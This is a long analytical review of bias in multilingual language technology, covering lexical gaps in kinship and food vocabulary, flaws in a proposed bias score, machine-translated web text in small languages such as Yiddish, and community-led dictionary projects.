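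Most of the words checked for equivalents in another language still come from English. The LingoGap researchers could export 2,364 English food words directly from the UKC, but they had to search an ordinary dictionary to get 1,607 Arabic ones. A longer source list gives more chances to find gaps in the other language. That and the many English words for alcoholic drinks and pork are probably two reasons they recorded 1,532 gaps in Arabic and only 608 in English. The difference is therefore weak evidence of which language has the richer food vocabulary.

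### Kinbank and the problem of empty cells

*Kinbank*, by Passmore, Barth and colleagues, lists kinship words from 1,229 languages. Its 210,903 entries come mostly from ethnographies, grammars and word lists. It complements the kinship database behind the UKC, which has only 1,911 words.

Kinbank is organised around a core list of 115 types of relative, such as a man's younger brother or a woman's father's elder sister, and records the word speakers use for each. English *uncle* would appear in several entries. This makes it easy to see which relatives share a term, but it doesn't show whether the term is specific to any of them. Khalilia and colleagues point out that Kinbank gives Javanese *sedulur misan*, "cousin", for 96 kinds of cousin. The UKC lists the word once, under "cousin", and records the narrower concepts as gaps.

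Converting one database into the other by treating every repeated word as a sign of gaps would sometimes give wrong results, because many of Kinbank's sources are less detailed than its list. If an old grammar gives a word for "father's brother", the compilers enter it in four cells, for elder and younger brothers and for male and female speakers. The language may have separate words for a father's elder and younger brothers that the grammar omits.

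Empty cells are ambiguous too. Passmore and colleagues say that an empty cell may mean that speakers don't treat the person as a relative, or only that the source didn't mention the term. Cousin terms are again often missing, and the data include all sibling and cousin terms for only 506 of the 1,229 languages. Two teams independently entered 44 of the languages, and their agreement on which relatives share a word was 0.80 after allowing for chance. That is good agreement, but trained people working on the same language still sometimes recorded different systems.

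### A Māori word for a sibling

Even specialists in lexical gaps can get a definition wrong. Bella and colleagues say that a Māori man uses *teina* for his elder brother and a woman uses it for her elder sister. They seem right about the speaker's sex, but they appear to have reversed the age. *Teina* is generally understood to mean a younger sibling of the same sex, and *tuakana* an elder one. A Māori speaker or a specialist dictionary should be consulted before anyone copies either definition into a database.

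If the definition is reversed, the usual automatic checks might not catch it, because the entry still has a real Māori word, a plausible meaning and a valid place in the hierarchy. A translation program that relied on the entry would turn a man's younger brother into his elder brother, as Google Translate did in 2021.

Food entries can go wrong in the same way. Khalilia and colleagues give Arabic *laḥm baqar* as an example of a local concept and define it as beef from a cow slaughtered according to Islamic rules. The phrase literally means "cow meat" and is the ordinary Arabic term for beef. Many speakers may assume that the beef they buy is halal, but a butcher in London could use the same phrase for beef that isn't. If the phrase means only "beef", the database has recorded a difference between Arabic and English that doesn't exist.

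## Measuring whether a system favours some languages

Google Translate handled kinship terms far better in Russian than in Mongolian, and a dictionary built on English word meanings cannot include some everyday Swahili words. Bella and colleagues call both problems language modelling bias and propose a score for comparing its strength across systems.

They first define language modelling bias in words. A technology has this bias when, because of its design, it represents or processes some languages less precisely or efficiently than others, which makes it harder for speakers of those languages to communicate. The same four researchers have also made the stronger claim that speakers of the disadvantaged language have to simplify or adapt what they say to fit the defaults of the favoured one.

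The formal definition compares two languages, A and B. The technology performs some operation o, such as translation, on comparable sets of sentences, U_A and U_B. It is biased if, for at least one pair of languages it supports,

Perf(o(U_A)) ≫ Perf(o(U_B)),

where Perf is any measure of performance and ≫ means "distinctly better than". The definition doesn't specify how big the difference must be.

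The verbal definition covers only differences that come from a technology's design, while the formula covers differences with any cause. Bella and colleagues acknowledge that if the formula were applied without conditions, every technology would count as biased, because none performs equally well in any two languages.

### Design limits and data shortages

Suppose two translation systems each get 90 percent of test sentences right in Russian and 60 percent in Mongolian. Their developers then train both on as much Mongolian text as Russian. The first system rises to 88 percent in Mongolian and the second stays at 60. The first was short of data and the second has a design limit, but nobody could have known this from the original results.

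Researchers can sometimes keep the amount of data equal across languages. Bella and colleagues cite experiments with artificial languages that differ in one grammatical feature, which show how well different network designs handle that feature. A similar check on Google Translate would require retraining it on balanced text, which outsiders can't do.

Researchers can also directly measure one part of a language model, the way it splits text into tokens. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compares how many tokens the same content takes in different languages. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in Amharic, the ratio, called tokenizer parity, is 2.5. This ratio doesn't completely isolate the effect of design, because developers usually choose the tokens by counting common letter sequences in a collection of text, and adding Amharic text could change the ratio.

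### Calculating the score

The score is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of performance across languages divided by the mean. Bella and colleagues calculated it for Google Translate from the 50-sentence kinship test. The average semantic distances, where 0 is perfect, were 0.34 for Russian, 0.38 for Japanese, 0.90 for Korean, 1.06 for Hungarian and 1.12 for Mongolian.

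1. The mean is 3.80 / 5 = 0.76.
2. The differences from the mean are −0.42, −0.38, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.36.
3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.56.
4. Dividing by one less than the number of languages gives 0.56 / 4 = 0.14, and the square root of that is 0.374.
5. The score is 0.374 / 0.76 = 0.49.

In step 4, some people divide by the number of languages, which would give 0.44, so two scores can be compared fairly only if they are calculated with the same formula.

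The score of 0.49 means little by itself, because Bella and colleagues intended it for comparison with other translation systems but don't give a score for any other. The figure also doesn't show which languages the system favours. A system with the same five distances in the opposite order, best in Mongolian and worst in Russian, would also score 0.49.

### Comparing five dictionaries

The score works best for dictionaries, because researchers can judge what a dictionary's structure allows regardless of how complete its entries are. Giunchiglia, Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Representing interlingual meaning in lexical databases*, built a test from 32 concepts about family, rivers, horses and rice. Native speakers of English, French, Italian, Chinese, Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Hungarian and Mongolian gave a word or recorded a gap for each concept, producing 160 words and 128 gaps.

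A complete dictionary of these words would need 1,959 links: 431 between words with the same meaning, 1,139 between broader and narrower words, and 389 that mark a gap. Bella and colleagues worked out by hand how many of these links each database could hold, then calculated the bias scores from the coverage in each language.

| Database | Same meaning | Broader or narrower | Gaps | Coverage of all links, by language | Bias score |
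|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Multilingual Wordnet | 88.9% | 61.6% | 0% | English 68%, Asian languages 49–51% | 0.120 |
| IndoWordNet | 77.3% | 90.1% | 0% | Indian languages 75–76%, others 59–68% | 0.079 |
| BabelNet | 100% | 100% | 0% | 77–83% | 0.031 |
| Open Multilingual Wordnet, second version | 100% | 80.9% | 100% | 86–92% | 0.023 |
| Universal Knowledge Core (UKC) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

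The first Open Multilingual Wordnet uses English as its pivot and can express only 18 of the 32 concepts. It does best in English, while IndoWordNet, with Hindi as its pivot, does best in Indian languages. The favoured languages change with the pivot, which is good evidence that the pivot makes a database favour some languages.

The scores measure what the databases could hold, which can differ greatly from what they contain. BabelNet could hold all eight Chinese words for cousins, but Giunchiglia and colleagues found most of them attached to the English meaning "cousin" and the rest missing. The second Open Multilingual Wordnet had no released content of its own yet, so they judged it from its developers' publications. IndoWordNet covers only Indian languages, so its figures for French and Chinese are hypothetical.

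The researchers also chose subjects in which languages differ widely. They acknowledge that including more European languages, or choosing a more uniform subject such as mathematics, would have made the results more even.

The UKC's score of zero needs particular caution, because Bella and Giunchiglia help to develop the UKC. A database scores better on their test if it represents meanings specific to one language, exact equivalents, broader and narrower words, and gaps, and they designed the UKC to represent all of these. Bella and colleagues say they expected the result.

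BabelNet's result shows how much the choice of criteria matters. It did worse only because it doesn't record gaps. Without that criterion, it would have 100 percent coverage in every language and would also score zero. Recording gaps is a reasonable requirement, but another team might also have checked whether a database records the region, religion or period in which people use a word, and nobody has tested the UKC on that.

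The zero doesn't apply to the UKC's contents either, which Bella and colleagues acknowledge are still biased.

### Five language models from 2023 and earlier

Bella and colleagues also scored five language models, using accuracies that Hlavnova and Ruder had published for simple questions in 12 languages. These old models are still useful for testing the score. The third and last columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

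| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst language | Bias score from accuracy | Bias score from error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-S | 40.4% | 43.1 points | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| PaLM-M | 60.7% | 49.4 points | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| mT5-XXL | 41.8% | 31.1 points | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| PaLM-L | 84.7% | 21.9 points | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| PaLM 2 | 92.8% | 14.4 points | 0.05 | 0.66 |

PaLM 2 is the least biased model if bias is measured as the standard deviation divided by average accuracy, but the most biased if the standard deviation is divided by the average error rate. Both calculations use the same answers and the same standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, but the average accuracy is 92.8 percent and the average error rate is 7.2 percent.

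PaLM 2 answered most questions correctly in every language, but it was wrong more than nine times as often in Swahili (16.1 percent) as in French (1.7 percent). Bella and colleagues hoped that dividing by the mean would make scores comparable between different measures of performance. These figures show that it doesn't, so it makes no sense to compare Google Translate's 0.49, which comes from distances, with PaLM 2's 0.05.

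The score can also fall while the gap between languages grows. PaLM-M's best and worst languages are further apart than PaLM-S's, but PaLM-M has a lower score because its average accuracy is 20 points higher.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a system's design. Bella and colleagues point out that the language models' scores depend largely on training data, and the same caution applies to Google Translate.

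### When a better score means a worse system

A system that is equally bad in every language scores zero. If a dictionary covers 10 percent of the links in each of three languages, its standard deviation is 0 and so is its score. A dictionary that covers 80, 90 and 100 percent has a mean of 90, a standard deviation of 10 and a score of 0.11. The second dictionary looks more biased, but speakers of all three languages would be better off with it.

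Distances cause a different problem, because lower values are better. If Google Translate improved by 0.30 in all five languages, Russian would fall from 0.34 to 0.04 and Mongolian from 1.12 to 0.82. The standard deviation would still be 0.374, but the mean would fall from 0.76 to 0.46, so the bias score would rise from 0.49 to 0.81. A perfect system would have a distance of 0 in every language, and its score would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

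Something similar happens in the published data. In the test by Khishigsuren and colleagues, translations were worse for every language on sentences containing a lexical gap than on the full set, but the bias score was 0.19 for those sentences and 0.49 for the full set. By this measure, Google Translate was less biased on the sentences that were supposed to reveal the bias.

The score also depends on which languages are included. Without Russian and Japanese, the score for the full set falls to 0.11, even though the average distance worsens from 0.76 to 1.03.

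Tests on which guessing earns points also distort the bias score. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the largest models in six open families got 60 to 69 percent right in the languages with the fewest resources, on a test where guessing would get 50 percent. A model that gets 99 percent in one language and 65 percent in another has a bias score of 0.29. If only the points above 50 count, its results are 49 and 15, and its bias score rises to 0.75.

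### Newer ways to measure the difference

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, make the same criticism of the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality. Both can give a perfect result to a model that is weak in every language. *DEPART* instead estimates how far a typical language departs from the result expected for a given model and test. Across seven open-weight models and 63 languages, this departure was about 8 percentage points on tests of understanding and 9 on tests of reasoning. Percentage points are easier to interpret than a ratio, and the estimate is the same whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rates.

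Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that a language's script, family, level of resources and distance from English accounted for 79 percent of the variation between languages in understanding and 92 percent in reasoning. But this doesn't separate the effects of design from those of data, because languages with less common scripts often have less text as well.

Another approach adjusts for differences in difficulty between languages and tests. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, divide a model's result by the result expected from a typical model in that language and task. If typical models get 80 percent in English and 40 percent in Hausa, a model that gets 72 and 36 percent has a ratio of 0.9 in both. The researchers then calculate the coefficient of variation of these ratios.

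This adjustment helps when languages appear in different tests. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by plain average, but only because it appeared in a single, fairly easy test. After the adjustment, it ranked 34th. The same analysis found that GPT-4 performed better overall than two older, specially trained models, but less evenly across languages.

The drawback is that the adjustment treats current performance as normal. If every translation system rendered "younger brother" as "elder brother" in Mongolian, the expected result would be low and no system would look unfair. Hu and colleagues deliberately measure whether a model does as well as current resources allow, not whether speakers of different languages get equal service.

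Many recent studies simply report the gap between English and other languages, which can be tiny for the best models but does not show how accurate they are. On a maths test in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 0.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8) and an accuracy of 99.3 percent outside English. In a minimal setting, its gap was also 0.4 points, but its accuracy outside English was 86.5 percent.

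The result also depends on the task and on what counts as success. Claude Opus 4.7 had no clear gap on the maths test. On longer tasks for AI agents, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that the model did 9.1 points worse outside English when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points worse when all three had to succeed. People who rely on an agent every day would probably care more about the second figure.

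Translation tests still show large differences between models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated text through several languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 for well-resourced languages and 79.4 for low-resource ones, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 79.0 and 27.8. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian languages, the leading models again performed much more evenly across languages than the open-weight ones.

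### What to report beside the score

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a paper on hidden marks in AI-written text, sets a sensible example for reporting results. It gives the result for each language, the mean, the worst result and the number of languages below 80 percent of the best result. It also gives an index equal to half the squared coefficient of variation. This index has the same weaknesses as the bias score, but they matter less when readers can see the other figures.

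The five distances for Google Translate, their mean of 0.76 and their worst value of 1.12 are more informative than 0.49. Readers also need to know that lower is better, that each distance comes from only 50 sentences, and that nobody controlled for the amount of training text. With so few sentences, the difference between 0.34 for Russian and 0.38 for Japanese could easily be due to chance, so a confidence interval for each language would help.

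Results for kinship and food words should appear separately from general scores. Maths problems translated from English rarely need a word that English lacks, so a model could score almost equally well on them across languages and still confuse a language's words for elder and younger brother.

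## Whether adding languages makes the problem worse

Google Translate added 110 languages in June 2024. In *Diversity and Language Technology*, Helm, Bella and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of expansion can reduce linguistic diversity if the technology's design stays centred on English, because speakers of the new languages then get tools that omit or distort whatever English has no word for. In the preprint, they write that many such efforts produce flawed results, but in the later journal version they write only that some do.

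The same four researchers, Bella and colleagues, want small languages to be supported. They call the recent progress in supporting new languages undeniable and run a project that adds languages, but they object to adding a language without involving the people who speak it.

### What would count as worse

"Worse" could mean more wrong words in total, a wider gap between languages, or damage to a language's own written record. A change can be bad in one of these ways and good in another.

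Adding a language can raise a translation system's error rate without making anyone's translations worse. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 sentences wrong, and its developers add Mongolian, where it gets 40 of 200 wrong. The number of errors rises from 50 to 90, and the error rate from 5 to 7.5 percent. The original languages still have only 50 errors, and Mongolian speakers gain 160 correct translations.

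Whether the gap has widened depends on how one counts languages the system doesn't support. Bella and colleagues' bias score covers only supported languages, so adding one that the system handles poorly normally raises the score. If unsupported languages are scored as zero, adding a language such as Mongolian narrows the gap. Scoring them as zero seems closer to what a Mongolian speaker would care about.

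Neither figure measures damage to the written record. People paste machine translations into websites and encyclopedias, and those pages remain after the system has improved.

### Dictionaries translated from English

The easiest way to add a language to a multilingual dictionary is to go down a list of English meanings and ask for the equivalent of each. This shows which English meanings the new language has no word for, but it misses words that English lacks, such as *wali* (cooked rice), because nothing on the list prompts the compiler to enter them.

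The volunteers who compared English and Arabic food words found no English equivalent for 608 Arabic words, two-thirds of the Arabic list. They would have missed all of these if they had worked from the English list alone. Anyone comparing the two languages in a dictionary built that way would conclude that Arabic has a poor food vocabulary and English a complete one.

The number of false links also grows as languages are added. If ten languages each have one word for raw rice and one for cooked rice, all attached to the English meaning "rice", each pair of languages has two right links and two wrong ones. With 45 pairs, that makes 90 wrong links. An eleventh language of the same kind adds 20 wrong links and 20 right ones, so the share of wrong links stays at half.

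Adding languages with this method makes the problem worse in that it produces more wrong words, but a half-right dictionary is still more useful than none to someone who can spot the errors. Fixing them doesn't require adding fewer languages. Separate entries for raw and cooked rice would correct all 110 wrong links at once.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

Translation systems and chatbots learn from web text, some of which came from earlier translation systems. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much. They took sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that another team had already matched with their translations, and grouped all the versions of each sentence. The resulting dataset had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

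The main sign of machine translation was the number of languages in which a sentence appeared. Few people would pay translators to put an ordinary web page into eight languages, but a free program can do it in seconds. Average scores on an automatic measure of translation quality support this reasoning, falling from 74.5 for sentences found in two languages to 68.3 for those found in eight or more. In the ten languages with the least data, the average translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

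The paper's figure of 57.1 percent is the share of translated sentences that appeared in three or more languages, not the share of the web that machines translated. Only 9.4 percent of the English sentences and 17.5 percent of the French ones had any translation in the collection.

Thompson and colleagues infer that machines produced a large fraction of all web text in small languages. They are probably right, but they couldn't calculate the translated share for the 36 languages with the least data, and their quality scores come only from pairs among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The web pages they studied date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made it easy to generate text in bulk, so the share may well be higher now.

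The subject matter changes too. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic.

| Topic | Sentences found in two languages | Sentences found in eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and opinion | 22.5% | 40.1% |
| Jobs and education | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Food and drink | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Most of the conversation and opinion sentences in a sample the researchers looked up came from low-quality English articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. A Swahili version of that article would add plenty of fluent text to the web but hardly any words for rice. The food figures rest on few sentences, though, so the drop may be partly chance.

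### A count for Yiddish

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct count by checking the pages labelled Yiddish in mC4, a large web collection that Google built to train a multilingual model.

| What the page was | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish from known native sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, mislabelled | 31,485 | 21.9% |
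| Fragments, mixed pages and small sources | 8,871 | 6.2% |

Machines wrote about 41 percent of the Yiddish, not counting the Hebrew and the last group. The true share could be higher, because the researchers identified these pages partly by their web addresses and treat the figure as a minimum. The Hebrew pages are a problem more specific to Yiddish, because the two languages share an alphabet.

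The Yiddish collection had about 300 million words but contained far less Yiddish than that.

### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia matters more for small languages than for English because those languages have so little else online. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published in September 2025, reports that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimates that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contain machine-translated portions.

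Wikipedia is the largest source of online text for some languages with few speakers, so MIT Technology Review warns that AI systems trained on Wikipedia can pick up its errors. The Wikipedia figures are estimates by volunteers and journalists, and they count a page with one translated paragraph the same as a page with ten. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) repeats the warning but relies on the same investigation, so it isn't independent evidence.

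*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that editors of African-language editions struggle to find sources in their own languages, which is an understandable reason to use translation. Researchers have given them little help, since only 12 of the studies in the review went beyond English and only three used more than two languages.

### How errors could feed on themselves

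In the invented example, human translators wrote the Mandarin word for an elder brother in 60 of 100 sentences, and the system wrote it in all 100. If the web held equal amounts of human and system translations, the share for "elder brother" would rise to (60 + 100) / 200, or 80 percent. A new model trained on this mixture would be more strongly biased toward "elder brother" than the old one was.

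Machine-translated training data also makes contextual clues less useful. When pages call a brother three years younger than the writer an "elder brother", the next model trained on them learns to give age less weight when choosing the word for "brother".

Some evidence supports the first step. Bella and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Vanmassenhove and others, which found that machine-translated text had a poorer vocabulary and simpler grammar than original text in the same language. That loss happened in one round of translation. Nobody seems to have tested, with real web text, whether a kinship or food word disappears over several rounds.

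Developers can also break the cycle by removing machine translations before training. Thompson and colleagues suggest discarding sentences that appear in many languages, but this may leave little text. The team behind another web collection told them that simple rules for detecting translation plug-ins removed most of the paired text it had gathered in small languages.

There is good evidence of damage to text on the web and reasonable evidence of damage to the text that goes into training data, but no evidence that speakers themselves have started to use their own language differently.

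### English habits in preparing and testing

Some harm comes from routine steps that work in English. Bella and colleagues give the example of deleting accents and "special" characters before training. This does almost no harm in English, but in Vietnamese it turns *bà*, a grandmother, into *ba*, which southern speakers use for a father. Adding more Vietnamese text wouldn't help if it went through the same step.

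Tests translated from English, such as FLORES+, have a similar weakness because they seldom require a word that English lacks. A model trained mostly on translated Yiddish may also do well on translated Yiddish but badly on text originally written in Yiddish.

To avoid this, Katz and colleagues assembled 5,287 sentence pairs from a newspaper and a journal whose authors write in Yiddish. They still had to use machine-translated questions to test reasoning and paraphrase, because no tests of those skills had been written originally in Yiddish.

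### Single words in 2,700 languages

*ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2026) is the widest test of vocabulary so far. It uses existing bilingual dictionaries to test how well models translate single words, such as Malay *ujan* ("rain"), into and out of English in 2,746 languages. Harder parts supply a sentence for context (525 languages) or require translating a whole sentence (211 languages).

The study tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did best on single words, and the table shows its scores.

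| Languages | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,746, average | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Indo-European family | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Zulu | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Spanish | 50.0% | 62.1% |

The Spanish row shows that these scores run low. The dictionaries are noisy, and Chang and Bafna note that a valid synonym counts as wrong if a dictionary omits it. Even so, these models had learned hardly any words in most of the world's written languages, so whether they could distinguish an elder brother from a younger one hardly mattered yet.

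All six models are tiny by current standards, and they were nearly two years old or older when the paper was published at a conference in July 2026. The results describe small models that people can run cheaply, not the best systems of late 2026.

ChiKhaPo also can't detect the errors that matter most here, because its dictionaries don't mark different senses. When a model translates an English word, any listed equivalent counts as correct, and every equivalent gets the credit. Suppose the dictionary gives "rice" as the only translation of both *mchele* (raw) and *wali* (cooked). A model that answers *wali* gets full marks for both words, including the one it never produced. A model that always answered *mchele*, even for cooked rice, could get the same score.

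### What happened when one developer covered more languages

The detailed ChiKhaPo results allow a rough test of whether covering more languages makes a model's translations worse. Two of the models come from the same company, Cohere. Aya-101 covers 101 languages and Aya-23 covers 23. The table shows the share of words each model got right when translating whole sentences.

| Language | Covered by | Into English: Aya-101 | Into English: Aya-23 | Out of English: Aya-101 | Out of English: Aya-23 |
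|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | both | 87.6% | 88.3% | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| Korean | both | 76.7% | 80.5% | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| Romanian | both | 82.8% | 85.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| Nyanja (Malawi and Zambia) | Aya-101 | 64.0% | 32.2% | 42.7% | 14.9% |
| Somali | Aya-101 | 53.7% | 34.1% | 39.5% | 17.5% |
| Telugu (India) | Aya-101 | 74.6% | 45.3% | 42.8% | 3.8% |

Aya-101, the broader model, scores 1 to 8 points lower than Aya-23 in the three languages that both cover (Spanish, Korean and Romanian) and 20 to 39 points higher in the other three. When translating out of English, the gap between Spanish and Nyanja is 14 points in Aya-101 and 44 in Aya-23. These figures suggest that covering more languages slightly worsened translation in the shared languages but greatly narrowed the gap.

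Aya-101 is built on mT5, which Google trained on mC4, a collection that includes a lot of machine-translated Yiddish. The model evidently learned a good deal of Nyanja despite the bad text.

The comparison isn't controlled, because Aya-101 is larger (13 billion parameters against 8 billion) and has a different internal design. Those differences probably exaggerate its advantage in Nyanja, but they make its small losses in Korean and Romanian more surprising, since a larger model should have had more capacity for both languages. The scores also cover words in general, so a model could gain 30 points in Somali and still confuse maternal and paternal uncles.

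### The case for an imperfect tool

Whether a flawed translation helps depends on what it replaces. A Swahili speaker who reads no English is better off with a recipe that uses the word for raw rice when it means cooked rice than with a page she can't read. If she would otherwise have asked a bilingual neighbour, the translation may leave her worse off.

Larger models also seem to narrow some gaps. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compares translation between related languages with translation between more distant ones, using open models of three sizes. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages.

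| Model size (parameters) | Related languages, BLEU | Distant languages, BLEU | BLEU gap | COMET gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 7 billion | 10.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.105 |
| 7 to 30 billion | 21.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 0.088 |
| over 30 billion | 29.1 | 25.1 | 4.0 | 0.049 |

As models get larger, the gap halves on the COMET quality score. On BLEU, it grows to 6.0 and then falls to 4.0, about where it started, though Sayeedi and colleagues mention only the fall. The score for distant languages is better evidence that size helps, because it quadruples. But some pairs, including English to Turkish, stay close to zero even in large models, and the study varied the size of the models rather than the number of languages they covered.

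Added text can also supply missing words if native speakers wrote it. Katz and colleagues collected 915 million words of Yiddish, about three times the amount labeled Yiddish in mC4. Nearly four-fifths came from scanned books, most of them from the past hundred years. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on this text, mixing in some English to preserve what the model had already learned.

The resulting model outperformed five open models of similar size on the paper's Yiddish tests. It also used more natural vocabulary and word forms, whereas general models tend to write Yiddish that sounds like German. Four of the five other models aren't advertised as supporting Yiddish, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training text and how much from more of it.

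Katz and colleagues also tried replacing some of the English with German, Hebrew, Polish or Russian, all of which have influenced Yiddish. The gains were small and inconsistent, and Yiddish books helped more than the extra languages did.

However, few small languages have 12,000 digitised books to draw on. Speakers may also want words that their old books don't contain. For example, Khanna and Li (2025) write in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that a model can't discuss science well in isiZulu if its training text has no terms for dinosaurs or evolution. A project that only preserved traditional vocabulary wouldn't solve that problem.

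### LiveLanguage and Masakhane

Bella and colleagues' alternative is LiveLanguage, which supports dictionary projects run by people where the language is spoken. A local institution, usually a university or language centre, decides the project's purpose, which determines the languages and subjects it covers, who does the work and which software they need.

Their example is a project to teach children the minority languages of the Italian Alps. It would concentrate on basic vocabulary, starting from a German or Italian dictionary and linking Ladin, Cimbrian or Mòcheno words to it. Teachers, students and local enthusiasts would do most of the work. A project to preserve local culture might instead begin with words for food.

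The local institution owns the results and decides whether to publish them, sell them, keep them private or share them with the Universal Knowledge Core (UKC). LiveLanguage provides software and usually free advice. Its partners have worked on Scottish Gaelic, Mongolian, Setswana, Arabic and several languages of India and Indonesia. The Gaelic dictionary has about 10,000 words, including local terms with no direct English translation.

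Under this arrangement, contributors can add words that English lacks, which addresses the main fault of one-way dictionaries. But a university doesn't necessarily represent the people whose language it records, and a central body still maintains the shared database. In 2024 that body was the University of Trento, with plans for a non-profit foundation to take over. Bella and colleagues also don't compare dictionaries made this way with ones made by outsiders.

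*The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, describes Masakhane as a collective of researchers who build AI tools for African languages. According to Bella and colleagues, its projects involve people from the language communities or, where that isn't fully possible, at least pass on skills to them. The projects use both human judgments and automatic scores to evaluate translations. Masakhane uses much the same neural technology as the large companies, so communities can be involved without abandoning machine translation for handmade dictionaries.

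Khanna and Li likewise prefer community-governed datasets to simply adding more data, and they want some of the money from AI to go back to the speakers. They count about 2,000 "Invisible Giants", languages that are strong offline and almost absent online, and describe them as having millions of speakers. But only about 400 languages have a million or more speakers, so this can't be true of them all. The category includes any language with above-median vitality and below-median online presence. Many of these languages must be fairly small, and one with 20,000 speakers may have no university to lead a project.

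This work is slow. Volunteers spent roughly 280 hours on English and Arabic food words. If each of 200 languages took as long, food words alone would take 56,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. The Yiddish model trained for only 207 hours on a single chip, though people had spent years collecting and scanning the books. Thirty years of work is a lot to ask of unpaid students, but paying for it would be a small expense for a company that already offers translation in 200 languages.

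### The missing comparison

To find out whether adding languages causes more errors, researchers could train four models of the same size and design:

1. one that covers only a few large languages;
2. one that also gets unfiltered web text in 50 smaller languages;
3. one that gets the same number of words in those 50 languages, all by native writers;
4. one that gets the native text plus a list of words and gaps that speakers have checked.

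Native speakers would then write test sentences in which the context shows which brother or which kind of rice is meant. If the second model did worse than the first in the large languages, that would mean adding languages had harmed them. If the second did worse than the third in the small languages, the cause would be the quality of the text. The fourth model would show whether projects like LiveLanguage improve translation or only dictionaries.

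No one seems to have published such a comparison. The two Aya models come closest to the first part, but they differ in size and design. The Yiddish model comes closest to the second, but it covers only one language, and the competing models were trained differently.

Measuring damage to the written record requires a different study, one that follows a language's web pages before and after a translation service adds it and compares them with pages in similar languages that the service left out. Google's addition of 110 languages in June 2024 would suit such a study. Researchers could count new machine-translated pages fairly quickly, but they would have to collect text from known human writers for years to find out whether people have begun to use fewer of their own words for brothers or rice.

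## Whether the errors show cultural bias and do an injustice

Paula Helm, Gábor Bella, Gertraud Koch and Fausto Giunchiglia, who introduced the term language modelling bias, think that errors with words for uncles or cooked rice are a moral problem as well as a technical one. Their argument, slightly tidied, goes like this:

1. Language technology handles the distinctions of some languages worse than those of others.
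2. Developers' choices cause much of this difference, so it isn't just that some languages are harder.
3. The distinctions matter in the lives of the people who make them.
4. Those people therefore have to adapt what they say to fit the software.
5. So the errors show a cultural bias and wrong those people.

There is good evidence of uneven treatment in how older translation systems handle kinship terms and in dictionaries built on English meanings, but the rest of the argument for cultural bias and injustice is harder to establish.

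### From uneven errors to cultural bias

Every pair of languages has gaps, so an error with an untranslatable word does not by itself show bias. English has 154 recorded gaps for kinship alone. Human translators also drop distinctions: four of the 11 Farsi speakers translated two kinds of uncle as one.

Any two languages each have words the other lacks, but some systems lose distinctions from only one side. A dictionary built on English meanings keeps the distinctions that English makes and loses many of the others. Translating through Hindi as the intermediate language favours Indian languages instead, so it is fair to attribute the advantage to the developers' choice of language. When a language has separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, a human translator can ask which is meant. A careless translator also misleads only a few clients, rather than everyone who uses a popular app.

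A more serious objection is that word frequency could explain the errors. A system might write "elder brother" because the term is common in its training text, without any bias toward English-speaking culture. In the Japanese example, the relevant frequencies are those of *ani* (elder brother) and *otōto* (younger brother) in Japanese text. If frequency is the right explanation, the system exaggerated a pattern in Japanese writing, so its error is a poor example of English bias.

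Developers choose which text to collect and whether the system always outputs the most likely word, but a choice can have uneven results without reflecting anyone's culture. In 2021, Jennifer White and Ryan Cotterell trained networks on artificial languages that differed only in word order. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, did better when the verb came first, as in Welsh, than with English word order, but this doesn't suggest that its inventors favoured Welsh culture.

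The cultural explanation works better for which languages researchers study. Lane Schwartz found that 83 percent of the papers accepted between 2013 and 2021 at ACL, the field's leading conference, were explicitly or implicitly about English. Researchers will therefore probably notice an error in English sooner than one in Mongolian.

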